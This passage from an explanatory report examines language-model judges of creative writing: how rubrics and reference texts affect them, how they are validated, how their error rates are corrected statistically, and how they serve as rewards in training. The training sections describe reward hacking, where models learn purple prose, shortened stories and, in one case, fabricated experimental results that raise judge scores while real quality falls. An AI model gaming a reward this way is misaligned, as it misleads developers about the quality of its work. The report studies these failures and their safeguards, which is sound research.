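| One list for each domain, by experts | 40% | 59% |
| Five criteria written by a model for each task | 79% | 87% |

Criteria written for each task helped both judges by more than chance could explain. Experts' lists of criteria for each domain did worst, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the variety of tasks and source material. The final version of the paper reports a similar pattern, with 84% agreement for task-specific criteria and 67% and 58% for fixed criteria.

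This seems to conflict with the small effects of rubrics in other studies. Murugadoss and colleagues found that detailed score descriptions added almost nothing overall, and a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement with people on creative texts by less than five points. WritingBench probably differs because its tasks may specify a length, a format and documents to use, and criteria written for each task can list these requirements for the judge to check. A rubric probably helps more with checking whether a text follows instructions than with judging matters of taste.

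The 84% may also overstate how well the judge separates good systems. The annotators compared responses from randomly chosen models, and models in the final table score between 3.20 and 7.91, so many of the pairs were probably unequal in quality.

Wu and colleagues also support their criteria with a training experiment. Small models improved greatly after training on the half of a text collection that the critic scored highest. In the first version of the paper, this training raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 7.43 to 8.49. But training on the whole collection raised it to 8.46, so the critic's selection added only 0.03 points. The improvement suggests that the texts were good but provides very little evidence about the critic.

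The weights in a rubric also affect the result. *iRULER*, a feedback tool for writers (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), combines four criteria in one example, with creativity worth 20% of the total. A text that rose on creativity from level 2 to level 5, the top level, would gain only 12 points out of 100. A competition judged mostly on originality would need different weights.

A reference text shows the judge what a good answer looks like. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its references from professional writing and works backwards to the instructions each text could have answered. Its 1,258 tasks include writing a whole text, expanding an outline, filling a gap and revising a draft. The judge, GPT-5.2, is also one of the 14 models tested.

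Feng and colleagues also used a model to help choose the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the professional texts, and they discarded any that scored below 4 out of 5. They then compared the remaining texts with responses from three models, without labels, and replaced the professional's text with a model's in 10.5% of cases. Scores that depend on these references may therefore favour writing that models already rate highly.

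Giving the judge a reference answer should help most when there are few good answers, such as when a missing passage has to fit the surrounding text. A good story can be nothing like the reference, and a judge that rewards similarity would score it too low. To measure the effect, a tester can run the judge with and without the reference on the same human-judged pairs and count how many verdicts change in each direction. If, out of 300 verdicts, the reference changes 30 from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by five percentage points. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

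### Validating a judge

The order of the steps matters, because a tester who sees the judge's verdicts first may change the human standard to fit them.

1. Draw a random sample of the comparisons the judge will actually make, with the same kinds of prompts and authors. Keep the close pairs. Set some pairs aside for practice, and settle the rubric on those. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that people add, split and revise criteria as they read more work, so the rubric needs to be final before the real test.
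2. Have several people from the chosen audience judge each pair blind.
3. Measure how often these people agree with one another.
4. Run the judge on every pair in both orders, with the model, prompt and settings fixed.
5. Report its errors separately for each kind of author, with a margin of error for each figure.

Suppose a tester follows these steps with 200 pairs, each with one human text and one machine text, and people prefer the human text in 100 pairs and the machine text in the other 100.

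| People preferred | Pairs | Judge picked the machine text | Judge picked the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine text | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The human text | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The judge's overall accuracy is 65%, but it picks the machine text in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second.

### Correcting for known error rates

These two rates make it possible to correct the judge's totals. Let a be how often the judge picks the machine text when people prefer it, and b how often it picks the machine text when people prefer the human one. If t is the true share of pairs in which people prefer the machine text, the judge's observed win rate for machines is

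p = a × t + b × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (p − b) / (a − b)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language-model judges. With the rates in the table, a = 0.90 and b = 0.60. If machine texts win 75% of a new set of comparisons, then

t = (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.50

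People would have preferred the machine texts half the time, so the apparent clear win is a tie. This judge would pick the machine texts in 60% of comparisons if people never preferred them, and in 90% if people always did. An observed win rate well outside that range suggests that the judge's error rates don't apply to the new texts.

The result depends heavily on the rates. If b were 0.65, the corrected figure would be 40%, and if b were 0.55 it would be 57%. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error, which is approximately

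√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)

Here n is the number of new comparisons, m₀ is the number of human-judged pairs used to estimate b, and m₁ is the number used to estimate a. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts on 1,000 pairs | 75% ± 3 points |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 50% ± 9 points |
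| Corrected, with each error rate measured on 100 pairs | 50% ± 21 points |
| The same, with unlimited new verdicts from the judge | 50% ± 19 points |

Dividing by a − b, which is only 0.30 here, more than triples the error from every source. Running the judge on more pairs hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs that humans judged.

Those 200 human verdicts would have been more useful without the judge if the tester had drawn them at random from the new comparisons. By themselves, they would have given a margin of error of 7 points. The correction is worth using when the human verdicts come from elsewhere, such as last year's entries. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate even if people preferred machine texts much less often in the old set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

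Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-judged items narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points. The corrected rate there is 0%, so the half of the interval below zero is discarded. A close contest with a weak judge needs far more human-judged items. In the worked example, a margin of error of 5 points would take about 2,800 human-judged pairs, compared with about 385 if people judged the new comparisons directly.

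The formula also treats the human label as correct, so each pair needs several readers. If the tester estimated the error rates from a single reader who matches the majority only 80% of the time, the 200 pairs above would give an a of 0.84 and a b of 0.66. If the majority then preferred machine texts in 70% of new pairs, the judge would pick them in 81%, and the correction would give 83% instead of 70%.

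### Combining a small human sample with many judge scores

Another kind of estimator starts with the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them. People assess a random sample of the comparisons, while the judge assesses all of them. Then

estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people prefer the machine text in 46% of 200 sampled pairs. The judge picks it in 73% of the same pairs but in 75% of the full set, so the sample probably contains slightly too few pairs in which people would prefer the machine text. With λ = 0.4, the correction adds 0.4 × (75 − 73) = 0.8 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 46.8%. If the judge favours machine texts equally in the sample and the full set, that bias cancels out because the correction uses only the difference between the judge's two rates.

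The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a version called PPI++, which chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the judge in the worked example, the best λ is about 0.4, which reduces the margin of error from 6.9 points without the judge to 6.5. Giving the judge full weight (λ = 1) would increase it to 7.4 points. As the judge gets weaker, the best λ approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human sample.

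If judge verdicts are plentiful, using the judge reduces the number of human verdicts needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between its verdicts and people's. The table assumes that the two systems are evenly matched and that the judge is equally likely to err in favor of either one.

| Judge's accuracy | Human verdicts saved | Human-judged pairs needed for a margin of 5 points |
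|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 385 |
| 60% | 4% | 370 |
| 73% | 21% | 303 |
| 90% | 64% | 139 |

The best off-the-shelf judge on LitBench, at 73% accuracy, would reduce the number of pairs that people need to judge by about 80. If professional readers cost $20 per pair, that would save about $1,600, minus the cost of running and checking the judge. A judge with 60% accuracy would save only about $300. Judges are often about this accurate when comparing two competent stories by different models, so in that case it is simplest to pay the readers and skip the judge.

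*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* applies the same idea to experiments in which researchers measure some participants' responses and have a model predict everyone's. The estimated effect is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the measured responses correct for errors in the predictions. Calibration to past clicks, by contrast, works only if the relationship between predictions and behaviour hasn't changed. The paper comes with software that helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

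### Comparisons that survive a weak judge

On a leaderboard, the order of the systems matters more than their exact scores. If a judge makes errors at the same rates for every system, it still ranks them correctly on average, but the gaps between their scores shrink. With the rates in the worked example, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 3 points. Detecting a gap that small takes many comparisons, but judge verdicts are cheap.

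Unequal error rates are more dangerous. Suppose people prefer each of two systems' texts to a human text half the time, but when they prefer the human text, the judge wrongly picks the first system's text 66% of the time and the second's 60%. The first system then appears 3 points ahead, the same gap that a real lead of 10 points would produce. More comparisons would only make the false lead look more certain.

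Correcting both systems' scores with the same pair of error rates can't fix this, because it multiplies every gap by the same number and leaves the order unchanged. Fiedler demonstrates the problem with two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered exam questions in mathematics and biology. Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct, and an answer key provided the correct answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

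| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Checked sample plus judge scores (PPI++) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

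Gemma did better than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind, and using the same correction for both models more than doubled the error. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a − b at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. In mathematics, the judge was better and treated the two models more alike, but it still put Qwen ahead when the models were tied.

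These questions have right answers, and a judge's errors on creative work could be larger or smaller than its errors here. Fiedler advises measuring a − b separately for each system, reporting how much it differs between systems, and making weaker claims if it is low or uneven. That advice applies to both kinds of task. A measured difference that could be zero is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that a − b is the same for every system, as the mathematics result shows.

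A weak judge is therefore most likely to rank two systems correctly when their styles are similar and the gap between them is large. A judge that ranks AI systems well can still rank human writing incorrectly, as Qwen3 235B did with literature reviews, so comparisons between human and AI writing need human verdicts even when a mixed panel is used.

A judge's scores are rarely reliable enough to separate near-ties at the top of a leaderboard, to compare a plain writer with an ornate one, or to compare systems scored by different versions of the judge. Leaderboard organizers could sort systems into broad groups instead of numbering them, and spend their budget for human readers on the few systems at the top.

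## Using a judge as the reward in training

When developers use a judge as the reward in training, its biases change how the model writes, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. A biased judge on a leaderboard ranks systems in the wrong order but doesn't change them.

### The training loop

Several recent projects train writers with a method called group relative policy optimisation. Each round has four steps.

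1. The model writes several drafts for the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each draft.
3. The training software compares each score with the others in the group: advantage = (draft's score − group's average) / group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the model so that drafts with a positive advantage become more likely and drafts with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose four drafts score 6, 7, 7 and 8. Their average is 7 and their standard deviation is about 0.7, so the best draft has an advantage of 1.4, the worst has −1.4 and the other two have 0. After hundreds of rounds on different prompts, the model's new drafts share the features that earned high scores.

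Only the differences between scores within a group of drafts affect training, so a judge that scores every draft two points too high does no harm. The model learns nothing if the judge gives every draft a 5, as Llama 3.3 70B did with machine-written stories. If the judge separates the drafts only by how ornate they are, the model learns to write ornately.

The training loop requires far more judgments than people could supply. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write long stories by having Gemini 3 Flash score roughly 7,700 texts. The judging cost about $60, or less than a cent per text.

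### What developers have disclosed

One of the more detailed accounts is *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba. The team started with over 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better story in each pair and explained its choice. The team kept the explanations only where Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first, which left about 1,400. They trained a reward model on these, then on the remaining pairs and on further pairs where several leading models agreed. The reward therefore reflects both the screenwriters' preferences and the preferences those models share.

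According to Rajendhran and colleagues, most earlier projects trained separate reward models. LongWriter-Zero, for instance, had rewards for length, quality and formatting. The POLARIS team, from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, used an off-the-shelf judge instead. The judge's rubric awards points for six strengths, such as character and voice, and deducts them for ten faults, such as predictability.

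Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), at the University of Illinois and Microsoft, applied the same loop to research proposals in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. GPT-4.1 scored each proposal on feasibility, relevance and distance from earlier work, and the average of the three scores was the reward.

All these papers describe research models, so they are weak evidence about which rewards shaped the prose of commercial chatbots.

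### Why a useful measure can be a poor target

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score for a story combines the story's quality with the judge's bias and noise. Bias and noise make the scores of existing stories less accurate, but training a model to raise its score can increase any of the three parts, and bias is often the easiest to increase.

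The simplest case involves no training. A model writes 16 drafts and the judge picks the best. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.35 with human ratings, and both follow a bell curve. The highest of 16 scores will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected human rating = 0.35 × 1.77 = 0.62 standard deviations above the mean

The judge's scores overstate the improvement almost threefold, but readers still get a better story. Under these assumptions, more drafts always help. With 1,000 drafts, the judge's pick would be 3.24 standard deviations above average by the judge's scores and 1.13 by people's.

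Rare but large errors can reverse this. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is the kind of ornate nonsense that some models rate highly. The judge scores it above every other draft, while people rate it three standard deviations below average.

| Drafts to choose from | Human rating of the judge's pick, no nonsense | Human rating of the judge's pick, one draft in 1,000 is nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.36 | +0.35 |
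| 16 | +0.62 | +0.56 |
| 100 | +0.88 | +0.51 |
| 1,000 | +1.13 | −1.48 |

When the judge chooses among 16 drafts, the nonsense hardly matters because it rarely appears. With 1,000 drafts, it appears 63% of the time, and the judge picks it every time it appears. An ordinary test of the judge would probably miss the problem, since a random sample of 200 drafts has an 82% chance of containing no nonsense.

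Training a model on a judge's scores can do more damage than using the scores to select drafts, because training changes what the model writes. When a draft with a rare fault earns a high score, the model learns to write more drafts like it, and the fault can become common.

Correlation between judge and people gives only limited protection. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, show that the effect of one small training step on true quality is roughly

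change in true quality ≈ step size × average of (true quality × judge's advantage)

A positive correlation between the judge's scores and the true standard across a model's drafts predicts that the next small training step will help. But that step also changes the model slightly, and its new drafts may be harder to judge. If training has already removed the faults that the judge detects, the remaining differences between drafts will mostly be ones it judges badly.

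Ye and Benton observed this decline when they trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. An untrained copy of the same model was the judge, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. Opus's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps while the judge's kept rising. Agreement between the two also fell. Training directly on Opus's scores had raised them by 39 points out of 100, but the best version trained on the weak judge gained only about 3 points, or 8% as much. Because the expert was another model, the experiment doesn't show whether the judge's scores also diverged from those of human readers.

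The same pattern appears outside creative writing. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues that found it with trained reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with a rubric for medical answers. On a separate test, the trained model's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the judge's score kept rising to 72%.

Some loopholes appear only during training. Rajendhran and colleagues noticed that very short stories could get inflated scores because they contained fewer sentences for the judge to fault. This would hardly affect a comparison of stories of similar length, but a model in training could raise its score by writing less. The team changed the reward to give short stories less credit.

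### What happened when people read the results

The best evidence comes from studies that used a judge to improve writing and then asked people about the results. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used a small reward model as the judge. Professional writers had corrected 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, and the model learned to score the corrected versions above the originals. The table compares this study with the three training projects above.

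| Study | What supplied the reward | How the study used it | What people thought of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Reward model trained on writers' edits | To pick the best of up to 20 edited drafts | Nine writers ranked its picks above the first drafts |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model trained on screenwriters' and models' choices | Reinforcement learning | 72.4% preferred its stories to those from before this training |
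| Rajendhran and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric | Reinforcement learning | Two raters preferred it to the original model 67.5% of the time |
| Kargupta and colleagues | GPT-4.1 scoring three qualities | Reinforcement learning | No human win rate reported |

Using the edit-based reward to choose revisions clearly improved the writing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and a model trained on the same edits revised each one 20 times. The writers ranked the first draft, a random revision and the revision the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions.

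Individual writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of all comparisons. Agreement rose with the gap between the two texts' scores on the model's ten-point scale, from about 55% when the gap was at most half a point to 72.2% when it was above one point and 80% when it was above three. Editors could therefore use the reward model when its scores are far apart and decide the close cases themselves.

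This study used the reward model to select text, not to train the writing model, so the writing model could not learn the reward model's weaknesses. The reward model was also trained only on AI drafts and their corrections. Before using it to compare AI with published authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 paragraphs of published prose to its training data, with preset scores of 10 for award-winning authors and 7.5 for less established ones. Without such examples, a reward based on edits may steer a model away from common faults but fail to recognise exceptional writing.

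The Alibaba project gives the most direct evidence that a more accurate reward produces a better writing model. Li and colleagues trained the same story model with two rewards, one that agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of pairs and one that agreed on 54.1%. People preferred the stories from the model trained with the first reward 62.7% of the time. But the second reward was barely better than chance. The first reward also compared each draft with another from the same group, while the second scored drafts separately, so accuracy may explain only part of the difference.

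The POLARIS results suggest that a judge used in training can overstate the improvement, even when training does improve the writing. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, the trained model's Elo leads imply an 87% win rate over the original model and a 68% win rate over Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. In a blind test, two people preferred its writing to the original's 67.5% of the time and to Qwen3.5-27B's 51.2% of the time (95% interval 41% to 61%). The comparison is rough because the judge and the people saw different prompts, and the Elo scores also reflected how closely stories matched the requested length.

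The study of research proposals reports human checks of 76.7% on impact and 72.4% on originality. These figures are easy to mistake for the share of people who preferred the trained model. They measure how often two annotators agreed with the models used for evaluation, based on 33 comparisons. One model, SciJudge, predicted which proposal would lead to more citations, and GPT-5.1 judged originality. Neither supplied the reward, so the checks don't show whether people agreed with GPT-4.1's training scores. (The originality figure should be 71.7%, since the underlying count is 43 of 60.)

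According to the evaluation models, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 0.5% to 30% on impact and from 2.5% to 56% on originality, measured against reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the abstracts and results of funded projects. The 33 comparisons checked by people included proposals from an untrained model and GPT-4.1 as well as the trained model. The evaluation models usually rated the untrained model's and GPT-4.1's proposals below the references, so high overall agreement could come mostly from these easier cases, and agreement on the trained model's proposals may be lower.

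A variant that also received rewards for its intermediate steps won even more of the comparisons on originality, at 62%. Its proposal for improving online lectures had a distinctive idea, but it also reported precise learning gains from experiments that nobody had run, a problem Kargupta and colleagues flagged themselves. A single proposal can't show that training caused the fabrication, but a reward for impressive proposals does little to discourage made-up results unless the judge checks for evidence.

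### Does training reduce variety?

A judge that scores texts one at a time cannot detect repetition between them. If a model writes nearly the same excellent story for every prompt about grief, each copy can earn full marks.

Long training on a judge's scores can cause mode collapse, in which a model's outputs converge on a narrow range, even with a stronger judge. When Ye and Benton continued training a writing model on Opus's own scores, the collapse became so severe that they ended the runs by hand.

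It is less clear how much of the sameness in ordinary AI fiction comes from rewards. One clue comes from *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, which measured how predictable stories by OLMo-2 and Zephyr were to a model from the other family after each stage of training. Nearly all the increase came from the first stage, in which the models imitated example answers. The second stage, in which they learned from pairs of answers ranked by preference, added none.

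Preference training, by contrast, made the stories more predictable to the family's own trained model but not to the outside one. It may strengthen the family's own style without making the prose more generic. The measure scores each story separately, so it doesn't show whether a model's stories became more alike.

Human taste may also contribute to the loss of variety. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work by Zhang and colleagues that attributes some of the loss to people's preference for familiar text. If that is right, even a reward that matched human choices perfectly could reduce variety.

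The research proposals became more varied with training. Kargupta and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort proposals into seven types of research idea, then calculated how many types each model effectively used. A model that used all seven equally would score 7. The score rose from 5.2 before training to 6.6 after. But a model can score 7 and still propose the same idea every time someone asks about a given topic. These studies show that reward training can reduce variety, but they don't show that it always does, and none of them used human readers to measure its effect on fiction.

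### Do judges pass on their tastes?

If a judge gives ornate prose higher scores, a model trained on those scores should learn to write ornately. POLARIS is the clearest example. When Rajendhran and colleagues trained models on the rubric's positive qualities, the models produced "systematically purple prose", so the team added a penalty for overwrought language. Human raters still found the final model's prose heavy and full of jargon, and one described parts of a story as trying too hard.

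This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the style, but it doesn't show whether Gemini's scoring preferences or the rubric caused the problem. A rubric that includes a distinctive voice as a criterion might encourage overwriting with any judge. Training copies of the same model with the same rubric but different judges would separate the two explanations.

A judge can also overrate a model that learned from it or from a related model, a problem called preference leakage. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found judges favouring models related to them by training data or ancestry.

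Gemini 3 Flash rated the trained POLARIS model above itself, by a margin that implies a 62% win rate. Rajendhran and colleagues take this as evidence that self-preference did not distort the ranking. But the trained model learned during training what Gemini rewards, so preference leakage would produce the same result. GPT-5.4, from another developer, also scored the trained model above Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that some of the lead was real.

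Some people also worry that AI writing will become more uniform if many developers use the same few judges. This is plausible, since Gemini models helped train both the Alibaba and POLARIS writing models, but still a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing writing models from several developers before and after they adopted a common judge.

Even a judge without these faults would have to adopt someone's taste. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,794 human comparisons of answers to creative and everyday requests. Some people preferred long, detailed answers and others short, direct ones. In a sample of 50 comparisons, two annotators considered both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time. Training with a single reward teaches the model to favour one taste over others.

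### Which safeguards work?

The evidence best supports collecting fresh ratings during training. In Ye and Benton's experiment, the judge improved when it learned from the expert's ratings of the writer's latest stories. Rewriting the judge's rubric recovered up to 35% of the improvement available from training on the expert directly, but later rewrites added little. Retraining the judge on about 3,000 expert reviews, then another 1,500 after every 500 steps, recovered around 80% of that improvement.

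The expert's written comments were more useful for retraining the judge than its scores. A judge retrained only on the scores failed within 200 steps of each update, even with several times as many reviews. Judges that learned from the comments alone did as well as those that received both. Imitating explanations lowered accuracy in the LitBench experiment, but those explanations came from a model that often disagreed with readers. The comments here came from the expert whose opinion defined success.

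The method would be expensive with human reviewers. At $20 per review, the first 3,000 would cost $60,000. Human comments would also vary more than Opus's, so a real project might need more of them.

Early stopping takes fewer resources. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, has people rate a sample from each copy, and keeps the one they like best. The developer can't rely on the judge's scores to decide when to stop, because they may keep rising after quality falls. A fixed number of steps doesn't work either, since Ye and Benton found that the point where quality began to fall varied between runs. They also found the damage hard to reverse, which is a good reason to keep earlier copies.

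Small samples make early stopping imprecise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and people rate 100 stories from each of two copies of the model, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 0.28, almost half the improvement in the best-of-16 example. Using the same prompts for both copies and asking readers to compare the stories directly should make the estimate more precise.

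A held-out judge, which plays no part in training, can reveal weaknesses specific to the training judge but is less likely to reveal tastes the two share. In the POLARIS study, the held-out judge, GPT-5.4, used the training rubric and scored the trained model at 52.1 and the much larger Qwen3.5-27B at 42.8. Human raters had no clear preference between the two models. A second model's approval clearly cannot replace that of readers, although the raters saw different prompts, so the results are not directly comparable.

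Another common safeguard penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This limits gradual drift, but *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites 2024 work by Kwa and colleagues showing that the penalty can fail when a judge makes rare but very large errors, since a small change in behaviour may be enough to exploit one. *RubricArmor* lists other options, including averaging several reward models and leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. These address weaknesses of one judge or criterion, but training will still reward ornate prose if all the judges score it highly.

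Diversity terms reward drafts that differ from the others. They target repetition directly but can also reward nonsense, since a scrambled story differs from every sensible one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* illustrates this danger in trying to make Zephyr's stories less predictable. Asking the model for an improbable story had no clear effect, but raising its temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did make the stories less predictable. The two authors read four of these stories, each paired with an ordinary one, and preferred the ordinary story in all four pairs. One of the less predictable stories contradicted itself about whether a river existed.

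A diversity bonus should therefore apply only to drafts that meet a minimum quality standard. To check whether the bonus works, a developer can generate 20 stories for each of several prompts, before and after training, and have people read whole sets as well as single stories. Readers who see only one story from each set cannot tell whether the other 19 have the same plot.
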